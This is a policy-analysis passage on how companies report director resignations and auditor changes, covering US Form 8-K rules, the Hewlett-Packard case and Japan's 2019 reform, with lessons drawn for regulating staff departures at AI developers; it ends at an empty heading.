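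Blue Wave's answer was far more specific than a standard filing, but it gave only the company's side of a dispute with its auditor and put all the blame on the auditor. A developer might write just as freely about a researcher's faults, so a regulator that asked the company a second time would also need to ask the researcher the same question.

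## Asking the person who leaves: directors' stated reasons for resigning

When a director resigns, the company and the director almost never report a dispute, and the harmless reasons they give are a poor guide to what happens next. Yet a director who resigns knows the reason, unlike a dismissed auditor, and can put it on the public record in a letter that the company has to file. If candour depended mainly on who answers the question, directors' resignations should be much more informative than changes of auditor.

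### When a company must report a dispute

Until August 2004, a company had to report a dispute with a departing director only if the director asked it to, as Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2010) explain in *The Dark Side of Outside Directors*. Since then, Item 5.02(a) of Form 8-K has put the duty on the company, whatever the director wants. The company must describe a disagreement over its "operations, policies or practices" if an executive officer knows about it and the company believes it caused the resignation, even in part.

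The company must file any letter the director has already written about the resignation. It must also give the director a copy of its own account no later than the day it files that account. The director may reply, saying whether the account is right, and the company must file the reply within two business days of receiving it. The company must ask a departing auditor for a letter, but it only has to give a director the opportunity to write one.

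If the company sees no disagreement of this kind, it has to report only the resignation and its date. It also has no duty to show the director the text, because that duty is part of Item 5.02(a). A company that wrongly denies a dispute therefore skips the step that would let the director correct the report.

Companies can also part with a director without filing a report. According to SEC staff guidance reproduced by the accounting firm PwC (2008), a company does not have to file Form 8-K when it decides not to nominate a director for another term, unless the director responds by resigning or refusing to stand for re-election.

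### How rarely companies report one

The 2004 rule probably brought more disputes into the open. Dewally and Peck (2010), in *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, describe 168 disputed resignations that Agrawal and Chen collected from Form 8-K filings between 1995 and 2006. More than 42% of them came in the last two years, about 35 a year, compared with about ten a year over the previous decade. The corporate scandals of the early 2000s may explain part of the rise, since they made boards and regulators more watchful.

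Companies still rarely disclosed a disagreement when someone resigned. The main study of directors' stated reasons, by Bar-Hava and colleagues, found that companies did so in only about 1.6% of its sample from 2004 to 2012. In *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations* (2024), Eckstein and Granov reviewed 54,404 Form 8-K filings that S&P 500 companies made between 2016 and 2024, and found 3,825 that reported the resignation of a director or senior executive. Four of these, or 0.1%, mentioned a disagreement.

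That percentage is probably too low as a measure of directors' candour. It includes senior executives, whose reasons the company has no duty to report. The sample also covers only companies that were in the S&P 500 when Eckstein and Granov collected it, so it leaves out any that collapsed in the middle of a boardroom fight. And the four filings covered 12 directors:

| Company | Directors who left | Reported dispute |
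|---|---|---|
| Williams Companies, 2016 | Six | A failed attempt to remove the chief executive |
| Bio-Rad Laboratories, 2017 | Four | "Executive personnel and corporate governance matters" |
| PG&E, 2020 | Dominique Mielle | How the company was carrying out the California governor's plan for it, and its decision to keep a consulting firm |
| Walgreens Boots Alliance, 2022 | Steven Shulman | The company's refusal to classify him as independent, which kept him out of several board meetings |

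Bio-Rad admitted a disagreement but named only its general subject, and none of the four directors wrote in afterwards to add detail. An investor could learn much more from the letters that Mielle and Shulman wrote. The trouble at Williams and PG&E, though, was already public before the filings. The Wall Street Journal had reported the Williams resignations a day earlier, and the governor had publicly demanded a new board at PG&E.

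Many of the other resignations must have been ordinary retirements. Eckstein and Granov argue that directors seldom give up such a well-paid position early for purely personal reasons, but that is an assumption, and they could not count the disputes that companies left out. One of their examples is Meta, which reported in 2022 that Peter Thiel would not stand for re-election and mentioned no disagreement. Journalists later described his objections to the company's spending on the metaverse. However, newspapers reported at the time that he was leaving to support political candidates, which weakens the example, because a disagreement counts under the rule only if it helped cause the departure.

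Their other main example is Dave Morton, who resigned as Tesla's chief accounting officer in 2018 after less than a month. He raised no concerns about the company's leadership or financial reporting, even in his exit interview. CNBC then reported that he had left because Elon Musk and other executives were not listening to him about a plan to take the company private. Tesla did not have to explain his departure, because he was an officer and not a director. But the case suggests that senior people who resign may not give their reason even when their employer asks them directly.

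### The reasons directors give instead

*Do independent directors tell the truth, the whole truth* (Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the reasons independent directors give for resigning are credible. These directors are supposed to have no ties to management that could cloud their judgement. They see private information, so they may resign to protect their reputations when they expect trouble. Directors who leave for this reason have a motive to hide it.

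Fahlenbrach and colleagues describe an early version of the study, which covered 900 departures from 2004 to 2007 and sorted the stated reasons into four categories, including disagreement. The company's risk of a lawsuit rose after departures in every category. If the harmless reasons had been complete, departures attributed to them should not have predicted legal trouble.

The published paper found that directors were more likely to resign if they had a strong reputation and if the company went on to perform poorly. The evidence also suggested that directors concealed their motives by giving benign-sounding reasons that nobody could verify. Investors seem to have partly suspected this, because they reacted negatively to the resignations. But they generally underreacted, and Bar-Hava and colleagues think this was probably because the stated reasons sounded benign.

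These are statistical patterns, so they cannot show which individuals were hiding something. A director can also have two reasons and give the more presentable one. A director with a demanding job who sees the company heading for trouble might truthfully say they lack the time, because a struggling company holds more board meetings.

Dewally and Peck found that directors who said they were leaving because they were busy were usually telling the truth. They studied 52 press announcements of resignations between 1990 and 2003, before companies had to report every departure, and compared them with 52 cases in which a director left without an announcement. The most common stated reason was other professional commitments (33%), followed by uncooperative management (23%). About 13% of the announcements gave no reason. The directors who said they were busy were mostly active professionals in their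 mid-fifties, and their companies showed no sign of inflated earnings or an overpaid chief executive.

In half of the 52 announcements, the director complained about management or gave some other sign of conflict, such as selling shares, citing poor results or declining to explain. That is far more than the 1.6% in the later filings. Part of the gap must come from the way Dewally and Peck found their cases, since newspapers are more likely to report a resignation when there is a quarrel. But the duty to report may also have changed what "busy" meant. Directors who left for good reasons could once stay silent, as could those with something to hide. Now every departure produces a filing, and both groups can cite "other commitments". The 26 "busy" cases are too few to prove this.

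Candid reasons were informative to investors. When the announcement suggested conflict, share prices fell by 3.1% more over three days than market movements would predict. They did not move significantly when the director claimed to be busy. Within six months, seven of the 26 companies in the conflict group had left the stock market, two of them through takeovers. The others tended to outperform the market over that period, and companies in the group were more likely to change their top managers. Dewally and Peck think the public criticism pushed boards to act, although they concede share prices may simply have recovered after a bad spell.

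### What a departure shows without a reason

Fahlenbrach and colleagues did not use directors' stated reasons for leaving, partly because they expected directors to hide the true ones. They followed 30,421 departures of outside directors (those who had never worked for the company) between 1989 and 2004, and separated surprising departures from routine retirements. In one version of the test, a departure counted as a surprise if the director was under 70. In another, it counted as a surprise if the director's chance of staying another year, estimated with a statistical model, was above 50%.

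After a surprise departure, a company was about 19% more likely to restate its earnings and 31% to 35% more likely to face a class action for securities fraud. Over the next year, its shares returned about 0.2 percentage points a month less than those of companies with no departures. Expected departures had no significant link with share prices.

Any damage from losing a capable director can't easily explain the restatements and lawsuits, because companies had usually published the faulty figures, or committed the alleged fraud, while the director was still on the board. The departure dates are approximate. Fahlenbrach and colleagues inferred each one from the next annual notice to shareholders, and 42% of the restatements came before the assigned departure date. They report that excluding those cases did not materially change the result.

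These increases start from a low base. In an ordinary year, 2.6% of the companies faced a fraud lawsuit, and the share rose to at most 3.5% after a surprise departure. For restatements, it rose from 2.1% to about 2.5%. An investor who sold after every unexpected resignation would nearly always be selling shares in a company that then had neither problem. Truthful reasons from directors would help investors pick out the few departures that matter.

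### Why directors stay quiet

Eckstein and Granov give four explanations for directors' silence. The most obvious is money. Shares and options made up about 63% of directors' pay in a 2023 survey of 600 mid-sized companies, so a director whose protest lowers the share price loses money too. But shareholdings alone can't explain the silence. Dewally and Peck found that directors who left over a conflict held more shares than others, perhaps because a large holding gives a director more reason to care how the company is run.

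Directors also worry about future board seats. Eckstein and Granov cite research by Marshall (2010), who found that directors who resigned in protest had a net loss of 85% of their board seats over the next five years. Some may have lost seats because of the trouble at the company they left rather than because they spoke about it. But Jiang, Wan and Zhao found that directors who dissented while still on the board eventually received more outside offers. Other companies may value directors who think independently but avoid those who have publicly embarrassed a former employer.

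Concern for reputation can also make a director speak. The directors in Dewally and Peck's conflict group were typically finance professionals who sat on the audit or pay committee. They would face questions if the accounts later proved false, so they had good reason to distance themselves early. Directors who left without an announcement were about ten years older and mostly retiring, so they had less reputation left to protect.

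Directors also often have personal ties, having served together for years and come from similar backgrounds. A director who resigns in protest leaves friends on the board to face reporters, regulators and perhaps a lawsuit.

The last explanation is legal risk, which grew after two decisions by the Delaware Court of Chancery in 2013. At Puda Coal, three independent directors learned that the chairman had apparently taken most of the company's assets without paying for them. They resigned, leaving him as the only director. At Fuqi International, directors resigned one after another while an internal investigation stalled. Shareholders sued both groups of directors for abandoning their duties, and the judge let the claims go ahead. The decisions found no one liable, but they didn't explain when a director can safely leave.

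Two of Fuqi's directors said openly that they were leaving over the investigation, and another objected to the hiring of an accounting firm. Most of the company's other filings from that period gave "personal reasons". At that stage the court treated the directors who had protested no better than the others. But the decisions make any resignation risky, so they explain less well why a director who has already decided to leave would keep quiet. A director might reasonably fear that a frank letter would prove how much they had known. A safety researcher at an AI developer would seldom face this risk, though shares and future employers would matter as much to them as to a director.

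The company has its own reasons to keep the filing bland. News of a boardroom dispute can lower its share price, attract a hostile bidder and bring questions from journalists or the SEC. When the director also wants to avoid attention, neither side has much reason to correct the other.

### How advisers shape the wording

A year after the new rule took effect, lawyers were already recommending standard wording. *Director Resignations* (2005), a post on the securities law website TheCorporateCounsel.net, noted that most companies reporting a resignation said there had been no disagreement, and recommended that others with no disagreement do the same. Many companies also gave a reason; the post listed other opportunities, health or age, and "personal reasons" as examples.

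The post warned companies not to "raise questions in investors' minds" by leaving the reason out. It criticised Monmouth REIT, a property company, for reporting that a director had given no reason in his resignation letter, though that may have been the most accurate thing Monmouth could write. The advice still made commercial sense. In Dewally and Peck's sample, shares fell by an average of 1% over two days when an announcement gave no reason, although the median fall was only 0.05%.

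The post also advised companies to "train directors in the art of drafting resignation letters". It said a good letter would give a reason and mention that no disagreement had led to the departure. This advice weakens the main safeguard in Item 5.02(a), the director's letter, which is meant to be a check on the company's account. If the company's lawyers have coached the director, the letter will match that account whatever happened.

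The post advised companies with a real disagreement not to hide it, and criticised two that had mentioned a director's letter without filing it. It identified about ten filings that disclosed disagreements, including a four-page letter from a director of Corinthian Colleges listing the problems he had seen there. But once companies with something to hide adopted the same denial, investors would learn as little from it as they do from the denials in reports on changes of auditor.

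### Hewlett-Packard and Thomas Perkins

The best-known enforcement case shows how a company can convince itself that it need not report a dispute its own directors had heard. In early 2006 Hewlett-Packard was investigating who had leaked details of its board meetings to the press. Thomas Perkins, a venture capitalist on the board, believed that he and the chairman had agreed to deal with the culprit privately. Instead, the company presented the findings to the full board on 18 May. Perkins objected repeatedly during about 90 minutes of argument. When the board voted to ask the leaker to resign, Perkins resigned and walked out.

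Four days later the company reported Perkins's resignation without mentioning the argument. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Hewlett-Packard Company* (2007), the company's lawyers had advised that Perkins disagreed only with the chairman, not with the company about its operations, policies or practices. Because the company had decided that Item 5.02(a) did not apply, it also did not give him the copy of its account that the rule requires.

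The company gave its own version that September, after Perkins and the SEC's staff had begun to ask questions. Hewlett-Packard's *Form 8-K* (2006) attributed his resignation to "personal frustration" with the chairman. It added that he had provided nothing in writing at the time and had confirmed that he had no relevant disagreement with the company. The SEC's order does not mention that confirmation. If Perkins did give it, he gave the first misleading answer himself, and might have repeated it in a letter written that day. A month after he left, he raised his concerns about the methods of the investigators, who had obtained telephone records by disguising their identities.

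The SEC rejected the company's distinction in May 2007. It found that Perkins had resigned over the decisions to bring the findings to the full board and to ask the leaker to leave. Both concerned how the company governed itself and handled sensitive information. The SEC did not have to prove that the company had meant to deceive anyone. In the statement announcing the case, Marc Fagel, an SEC official, said that the company had viewed the matter as a personal dispute and "opted to stay silent about the disagreement" (SEC, 2007).

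The SEC ordered Hewlett-Packard to commit no further violations. The settlement included no fine and no admission of guilt (Associated Press, *Hewlett-Packard settles SEC claim over director’s resignation tied to spying scandal*, 2007). In April 2008, SEC staff turned the finding into general guidance (reproduced in PwC, 2008) that companies must report a dispute over how the board handles a suspected leak. Companies can still try to describe other quarrels as personal.

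### Weak enforcement and the proposed remedies

Eckstein and Granov found few cases in which the SEC acted on an omission under Item 5.02. Besides Hewlett-Packard, they discuss Universal Bioenergy, which did not report its chief executive's resignation. The SEC revoked the registration of its shares, but mainly because the company had missed five annual reports and 13 quarterly ones.

On paper, the penalties could be serious. The SEC's *Final Rule* introducing the 2004 changes created a safe harbor against some fraud claims for companies that fail to file on time under certain items of Form 8-K, but left out Item 5.02. A company that reports a departure late can also lose, for 12 months, the right to use certain forms for selling securities. These penalties encourage companies to file promptly, but Hewlett-Packard did so and still had no reason to be frank.

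Eckstein and Granov propose that the SEC require every filing to include specific details, such as the reason for the departure, how much the company already knew about it and what the director will be paid on leaving. They also propose requiring companies to say explicitly whether a disagreement was involved. The 2005 post suggests that this second requirement would achieve little, because most companies were already making that statement and it had become routine.

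Eckstein and Granov would also require the departing director to sign the company's account or file a different one, and would penalise either side for leaving out something important. Silence would then become risky for the director. But a director who has signed a bland account has a new reason never to contradict it. They recognise this, and suggest rewards or lighter penalties for people who correct the record later. They would extend the duty to senior officers, which would have covered Morton, and legally protect directors who protest in good faith.

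Eckstein and Granov's most promising proposal is for SEC staff to interview some departing directors and compare their answers with the filings. Like Campion's survey of people who had left a university, these interviews would produce evidence that the employer had not written. Some directors would be as guarded with an official as they were in their letters. But the staff would also question the remaining directors, and the board's papers may help. Hewlett-Packard's minutes, for example, recorded that Perkins had "restated his strong objections" just before he resigned.

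## Rewriting a rule after stock reasons have taken over

Most of the remedies that Eckstein and Granov propose for American filings remain untried. Japan has tried something similar for changes of auditor. Its regulators found that companies kept giving the same stock reason. They learned the underlying reasons from departing auditors and rewrote the rules in 2019. Companies soon gave the stock reason alone much less often. By 2025 a few new reasons had become standard, which give investors more information but still seem to leave out some of the most important facts.

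### A duty to give reasons that produced "expiration of term"

The American rule does not require a company to explain why it changed auditors, but Japan has required this since 2008. A listed company must file an extraordinary report, roughly equivalent to Form 8-K, and notify its stock exchange. It must give the reason for the change and the events that led to it, along with the outgoing auditor's opinion of that account. If the auditor offers no opinion, the company must say so and explain why.

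Most companies met this duty with a stock reason. The *Survey on the Reasons for Changes of Auditor* (Japanese Institute of Certified Public Accountants, 2017) examined the reports of 216 listed companies that changed auditor between April 2014 and March 2016. Of these, 158 (73%) gave "expiration of term" as the reason, and 118 of the 216 (55%) wrote nothing more. Only one report included an opinion from the outgoing auditor.

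The phrase "expiration of term" is nearly always true. A Japanese auditor's term lasts about a year and renews automatically unless the shareholders' meeting decides otherwise. Most auditors stay when their terms expire, so a company that gives this reason tells investors when its auditor left but not why.

### What the phrase concealed

In 2016 the institute also asked the audit firms on both sides of these changes what had happened. Outgoing auditors answered for 127 changes at the end of a term. They said the client had ended the relationship in 88 cases, the auditor in 38, and both in one.

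When the client ended the engagement, the outgoing auditors most often said that the client wanted one audit firm for its whole corporate group (41 cases) or that they could not agree on fees (20). In six cases, a disagreement over accounting or auditing had destroyed trust. When the auditor ended the engagement, the most common reason was that the audit had become riskier (15 cases). Six auditors doubted the client's honesty, and five cited an accounting scandal. An investor would want to know about any of these reasons, but could not tell which one applied if the company reported only that the auditor's term had expired.

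The Certified Public Accountants and Auditing Oversight Board (CPAAOB), which inspects Japanese audit firms, found the same problem in its 2018 report. According to *Overview of the Cabinet Orders and Ordinances on Disclosure* (Okamura, Kataoka and Takahashi, 2019), roughly half or more of the companies had cited "expiration of term" as the reason for changing auditors. The board's own monitoring found reasons that included fees, dissatisfaction with the audit team, a policy of replacing long-serving auditors, and resignations by auditors who thought the client had become too risky.

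CPAAOB's *2019 Monitoring Report* (2019) compared the two sets of answers directly. It took 97 reasons that it had learned from outgoing auditors and looked up what the companies had announced. In 54 cases the company had cited "expiration of term":

| Reason the board found behind "expiration of term" | Cases |
|---|---|
| Audit fees | 31 |
| Resignation of the auditor | 13 |
| Change to the parent company's auditor | 3 |
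| Policy on selecting auditors | 2 |
| Dissatisfaction with the audit team | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

Auditors' resignations made up 21 of the 97 reasons (22%) and 13 of the 54 "expiration of term" cases (24%). An investor who read that explanation therefore learned almost nothing about whether the auditor had resigned.

The board's figures are a good check on the companies, but outgoing auditors have their own interests. In the institute's survey of changes that the client initiated, outgoing auditors blamed their own slowness, staff or long hours in only five answers, while the firms that replaced them gave those reasons 43 times. Outgoing auditors also cited fees more often than their successors did (20 cases against 12). An auditor that has lost a client would presumably rather say it was too expensive than admit to poor work, so the board's monitoring may overstate the importance of fees.

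The successors were not always well informed either. None of them reported doubts about a client's honesty, although six of the outgoing auditors had. In two of those six cases, the successor thought the client had ended the contract. Some auditors told the institute that a change often has several causes and that nobody can be certain which was the real one.

### What changed in 2019

In January 2019 a council convened by Japan's Financial Services Agency said that "expiration of term" was not an acceptable reason for a change of auditor. It said that a company that had disagreed with its auditor over fees or accounting should explain the disagreement, and that any other reason given to the public should be at least as informative as those auditors had given the oversight board during its monitoring (Advisory Council on Enhancement of Auditing Information Provision, 2019, *Improving the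 Provision of Information Concerning Accounting Audits*).

The council also wanted auditors to give their own account if the company's was one-sided and left out concerns about the audit. They could do this, for example, at the shareholders' meeting, where the law allows an auditor to speak even after it has resigned or lost the job. The council thought that Japanese auditors took too broad a view of their duty of confidentiality, which covers a client's secrets but not every unpublished fact. But it discussed confidentiality mainly in connection with unusual audit opinions, and it acknowledged that auditors would need more support before they could freely explain why they had left a client. In a notice on the council's report the same day, Takahama (2019), a vice-president of the accountants' institute, told members that they would have to explain themselves more fully than before.

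The agency then amended its disclosure ordinance with effect from 21 June 2019. Okamura and colleagues describe these changes:

- The company can include the opinion of its audit board, which oversees management and decides which auditor to propose to shareholders.
- The outgoing auditor can comment more freely. The old wording had tied its opinion to the contents of its audit reports.
- The company must state when the auditor's service really began. Many companies had given the start of the latest one-year contract, which made a long relationship look short.
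- An official guideline gives examples of reasons, so that companies can see how much substance the agency expects.

The guideline resembles what many auditors had asked for. When the institute asked them how to get companies to disclose the true reason, 65 of the 152 answers were proposals to improve how the existing rule worked. The most common of these was a list of reasons to choose from, and many auditors wanted to ban the use of "expiration of term" by itself. Another 24 answers were proposals to involve a third party, usually an independent body that would hear both sides and publish its findings, but the amendments did not create such a body. In 27 answers, auditors said that disclosing the true reason was too difficult because of confidentiality, the risk of lawsuits or the mixture of causes.

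### What companies wrote afterwards

The table shows the stated reasons across the board's reports, alongside what the four largest audit firms told the board about clients they had lost. An auditor could give more than one reason, and the two sets of cases overlap only partly.

| Year to June | Changes of auditor (due to mergers) | What companies commonly wrote | What the largest audit firms told the board |
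|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 116 (1) | "Expiration of term", often with no real reason | Mainly fees |
| 2019 | 192 (54) | "Expiration of term" with some explanation; far fewer gave the phrase alone | 81 changes: fees 54%, auditor resigned 19%, selection policy 12% |
| 2025 | 205 (9) | Higher fees, an audit and fee suited to the company's size, the auditor's long tenure | 57 changes: fees 67%, long tenure 51%, auditor resigned 7% |
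| 2026 | 133 (1) | The same reasons, with many auditors also declining to renew | 94 changes: fees 62%, long tenure 33%, auditor declined to renew 24% |

The board called the fall in 2019 "a sharp drop" but gave no percentage. It thought the council's report and a revised Tokyo Stock Exchange guidebook had probably caused the drop. The amended ordinance can have contributed very little because it took effect only nine days before the period ended. Companies seem to have changed their wording because regulators had publicly singled out the phrase and the exchange had told them to give the substantial reason.

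At first many companies kept the phrase "expiration of term" and added an explanation. CPAAOB's *2025 Monitoring Report* (2025) no longer mentioned it among the common reasons. The latest monitoring report (CPAAOB, 2026) showed much the same pattern, so the phrase does not seem to have returned in seven years.

### Whether the new reasons are a new formula

The new reasons have become standard too. A company could now write, "In view of our current auditor's long tenure, we compared several firms and chose one whose audit and fees suit the size of our business." This invented sentence combines the most common reasons in the board's reports, and almost any company leaving a large audit firm for a smaller one could use it. A program that measures boilerplate would score it poorly.

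Even so, citing fees or tenure tells investors more than "expiration of term" did, because some auditor changes have nothing to do with either. Outgoing auditors often gave the board the same reasons, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The auditor may be repeating what the client told it, and blaming the fee is comfortable for both sides.

Investors can also check a claim about fees, because companies publish what they pay their auditors. The accountants' institute did this in its survey for the 18 companies where at least one of the auditors had blamed fees and later figures were available. Nearly all paid less after the change, and in two cases the fee fell by half or more.

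The oversight board's later figures cover changes of auditor whatever the stated reason:

| Changes announced | Fee fell | Fee rose | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to June 2024 (106 cases) | 55 | 42 | 9 |
| July 2024 to June 2025 (185 cases) | 94 | 81 | 10 |

In the second year, fees fell in 64 of the 86 moves to a smaller audit firm, but in only 28 of the 91 moves between firms of similar size. An investor has good reason to question a company that says it moved to a similar firm to save money and then pays more. The company may still have an honest explanation, since its old auditor might have demanded an even larger increase, or might have declined to continue, leaving it to accept whatever price it could get, as CPAAOB suggests happened in some cases. Finding out whether companies use fees as an excuse would require matching each stated reason with the later fee, which nobody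 appears to have done since the reform.

The reasons given for auditors' withdrawals seem less complete. Companies sometimes report that the audit will take more hours and that the auditor cannot find enough staff. In 2026, smaller audit firms gave the board a fuller explanation. Some clients had worsening results or a weak accounting department, which made their audits riskier, and the firms could not spare the staff that a riskier audit needed. Investors could learn about problems at the company only from this fuller explanation. The board did not match the cases one by one, so some of the companies that gave the shorter explanation may have had no such problems.

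More serious reasons may be missing. Of the 66 changes the board examined at audit firms outside the largest four, eight involved fraud or doubts about management's integrity. The board's chart of companies' published reasons has no category for either, although a few such cases could be under "differences of opinion" or "other".

The 2019 report matched auditors' answers with the companies' announcements, but the 2025 and 2026 reports present the two sets of reasons separately. Readers therefore cannot repeat the earlier calculation to see how often "long tenure" now conceals a resignation.

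### What else could explain the change

Companies that now cite fees are probably disclosing a reason they used to leave out, because fees were already the main reason behind "expiration of term" before the reform. The underlying reasons might also have changed, since large audit firms have been reviewing which clients are worth keeping, given each client's risk, fee and staffing needs, and many clients have moved to smaller firms.

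Tenure is harder to interpret. In 2019, the largest audit firms attributed 12% of their lost clients to policies on selecting auditors, a category that included concern about long tenure. In 2025, they attributed 51% to tenure. Companies may have started to replace long-serving auditors, or tenure may have become a polite reason to give.

An amendment of January 2019 required annual reports to state how long the audit firm had served and to give more detail on its fees, according to guidance from the Japan Audit & Supervisory Board Members Association (2019), *Describing Audits under the Disclosure Ordinance*. Once investors could see that an auditor had served for 40 years, a company may have had more reason to replace it and a ready-made explanation for doing so.

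A new registration scheme for auditors of listed companies also produced unusually clear reasons. In the year to June 2025, 35 companies moved from one small or medium-sized audit firm to another because the old one had failed to get onto the register, and only seven did so the following year. A company loses nothing by reporting that its auditor was not registered, so these cases make the published reasons look more specific without showing that companies have become more candid.

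### When the auditor contradicts the company

Before the reform, outgoing auditors' opinions were rare but alarming. Sakai, an accounting researcher at Doshisha University, studied eight published opinions and reported in a *2016 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* that every company except those involved in mergers later fell into financial distress. The single opinion in the institute's sample was just as serious, because the auditor believed that the company had organised a cover-up that prevented a proper audit, and refused to continue even though the main executives involved had left. These cases are too few to show how well such opinions predict trouble in general, but they suggest that auditors gave them only when something was badly wrong.

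In the year to June 2018, the oversight board found no auditor's opinion on why a company had changed auditors. The following year it found several, and described two in which the auditor contradicted the client. One company said it had changed auditors because of how long the old one had served, while the auditor said the reason was fees. The other company said it had reviewed the contract after longer audit hours raised the fee. Its auditor said it had resigned because of the longer hours and because the company had begun new transactions with related parties, meaning people or businesses connected to it. Such transactions can be used to move money out of a company, and an investor who read only the company's account would not have known to ask about them.

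The first of these cases also shows that once "expiration of term" had fallen out of favour, a company could cite the auditor's long tenure to avoid mentioning fees. Nobody appears to have counted how often auditors have contradicted their former clients since then.

### Rules in India, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom

Other places have rules that address the same problem, but no before-and-after figures appear to exist for them.

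India's Securities and Exchange Board (SEBI) tightened its rules on auditors' resignations in October 2019. An auditor that resigns from a listed company must give detailed reasons and, depending on the date, first finish its work on the current quarter or year. An independent director who resigns must also give detailed reasons and confirm that there were no other material reasons. The effect of that confirmation is unknown. It turns an omission into a false statement, which should make a misleading letter riskier to sign, but it could also become a sentence that everybody copies, as the denial of a disagreement did in the United States.

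Hong Kong's listing rules require a company to announce why its auditor changed and whether there is anything else about the change that shareholders need to know. The city's audit regulator has taken an interest in companies that give fee disputes as the reason. Hong Kong would be a useful comparison with Japan, but it is unknown whether the regulator's attention has changed what companies write.

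In the United Kingdom, section 519 of the Companies Act 2006 requires an auditor leaving a listed company to send the company a statement of the reasons for leaving, whatever they are. The rule's effect on candour is also unknown.

### Results and costs of the Japanese reform

Japan largely got rid of the bare phrase, and most of the improvement came within six months of the council's report. Companies now commonly give reasons that investors can compare with published fees and years of service. There is much less evidence that companies have become franker about disputes, risky accounts or dishonest managers, which investors most need to know about. The better wording has lasted until at least 2026. It is uncertain how long the new reasons remained informative, because they had settled into a familiar set by 2025 and the board does not test them against individual cases in its recent reports.

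The reform seems to have been cheap for companies, which only had to add a few sentences to a report they already filed, although nobody appears to have calculated the cost. Finding out that the old reasons were empty was slow. Almost 11 years passed between the 2008 rule and the council's verdict on "expiration of term", and investors learned little from most of the explanations published in that time. The oversight board could discover the real reasons because it already had the power to inspect audit firms and demand reports from them. Without a similar source of information, a regulator of AI developers could ban one stock phrase and never learn the real reasons behind the next one.

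## Choosing checks that keep answers specific

If a regulator of AI developers lacked the Japanese board's access to the departing side, it would have to build checks into the disclosure duty. It could have officials question weak filings, bring in an author from outside the company, tie the deadline to an event, give the answers to people who will use them regularly, or ask fixed questions about facts that someone can verify. Companies have found ways around all of these checks, though some of these ways are easier to block than others.

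### Questions from officials

A company that receives a comment letter from SEC staff writes back, and may change the filing or agree to improve the next one. The exchange continues until the staff have no more questions, and the SEC later publishes the letters from both sides. A letter can therefore influence companies that never received it, because they can read what the staff asked a competitor.

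Companies that receive a letter seem to disclose more afterwards. *SEC comment letters improved disclosures and tax payments, study finds* (Diepenbrock, 2017) describes research showing that companies whose letters raised tax issues were more likely to give investors further tax information later and to pay more cash to the tax authorities. *Relative Risk Revisions and SEC Scrutiny*, a dissertation, reports that companies questioned about their risk factors expanded them the following year. But SEC staff often write to a company because something about it has changed or looks odd, so some of these companies might have added information anyway.

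Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, partly avoided this problem by studying companies that had received no letter. These companies revised their risk factors more in the following year if the SEC had questioned the industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers. After a letter to the industry leader, they also wrote more company-specific text. Brown and colleagues measured this by removing wording that was general or common in the industry and examining what was left, so copying the leader's new sentences should not have improved a company's score. A new danger facing the whole industry could have prompted both the letter and the revisions, but this is still the best evidence that a few well-aimed letters can improve many filings.

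The improvement may not extend beyond the subject of the letter. In *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, Haapamäki and Sihvonen analysed the first annual cybersecurity statements of 3,440 American companies. Statements from companies that had recently received a comment letter were neither longer nor more specific than the others. This was a weak test, because only about 4% of the companies had received a letter and the letters could have been about anything.

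Letters also take time. Haapamäki and Sihvonen cite Calderon and Gao (2022), who found that companies took an average of 26 days to answer letters about cybersecurity disclosure. Only about 10% replied within the ten days the SEC recommends.

Officials can miss problems, too. Mayew and co-authors (2020) found that when staff letters asked a company about countries the United States lists as state sponsors of terrorism, the staff were more likely to have overlooked an error in the company's financial reporting and less likely to ask about its accounting. An AI regulator could have a similar problem if the same few people reviewed both exit filings and incident reports.

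A company can most easily avoid an SEC comment letter by writing risk factors that resemble those of others in its industry, because SEC staff seldom question them. A regulator of AI developers could keep this from working by questioning every filing that lacked a reason someone could check. It would have time to do so, since 25 departures a year would produce about one filing every two weeks. It should also publish its questions where confidentiality allows, because they can improve other companies' filings only if those companies can learn what the regulator expects.

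### An author from outside the company

An outside author has less reason than the company to protect its image. The largest trial of outside authorship has been in auditors' reports. For decades, these reports on listed companies were nearly identical apart from names and dates, unless something was badly wrong. Regulators then told auditors to describe the hardest parts of the audit in their own words. Britain introduced a version in 2013, the international standard followed in 2016, and the United States began with its largest companies in 2019.

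The international standard calls these passages key audit matters, and the American one calls them critical audit matters. Under the American standard, a matter qualifies if the auditor had to raise it with the board's audit committee, it relates to material accounts or disclosures, and it involved "especially challenging, subjective, or complex" judgement. The auditor must explain why it chose the matter and how the audit addressed it.

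Investors seem to have learned little from the new passages. *Consequences of Adopting an Expanded Auditor's Report in the United Kingdom* (Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2018) found no significant change in investors' reactions, audit fees or audit quality. *Why Are Expanded Audit Reports Not Informative to Investors?* (Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson, 2023) found that investors already knew about most of the risks because the companies had disclosed them earlier. In the United States, PCAOB staff counted an average of 1.7 critical audit matters per report in the first year and found no systematic evidence that investors responded to the reports' contents.

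These studies measured reactions rather than wording, so they do not show that the text became boilerplate. It could easily become so, because the hardest part of an audit is often the same every year, and revenue and goodwill (the premium a company pays when it buys another business) are common subjects. An invented passage might read: "Testing goodwill for impairment was a critical audit matter because management's forecasts require significant judgement. We evaluated the reasonableness of those forecasts." Any auditor could use this passage for hundreds of clients. It covers the difficulty and the auditor's response, as the rule requires, but a reader cannot tell from it whether the forecasts were reasonable.

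KPMG's report on the 2013 accounts of Rolls-Royce, the British engine maker, included what KPMG had found on each matter, which the rule did not require. Few readers could have got those findings elsewhere. An outside author of an exit filing should also have to state their findings. A regulator would learn almost nothing from a statement that an independent reviewer "discussed the departure with the employee and the company", but might learn something from the reviewer's conclusion about the reason for the departure.

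Auditors may still have improved disclosure indirectly. *The Disclosure and Consequences of U.S. Critical Audit Matters* (Burke, Hoitash and colleagues, 2023) found that companies revised notes to their accounts when the auditor's new passages referred to them. A finance director who expects the auditor to point readers to a note has a reason to make it presentable.

Auditors also depend on the client for their fees and must show the audit committee a draft of the report. An AI developer that hired its own reviewer could similarly choose one who writes gently. The regulator could prevent this by appointing the reviewer and charging the developer. The reviewer would also have an advantage over the auditors in these studies, because a researcher's reason for resigning is usually not in any earlier filing.

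### A deadline tied to an event

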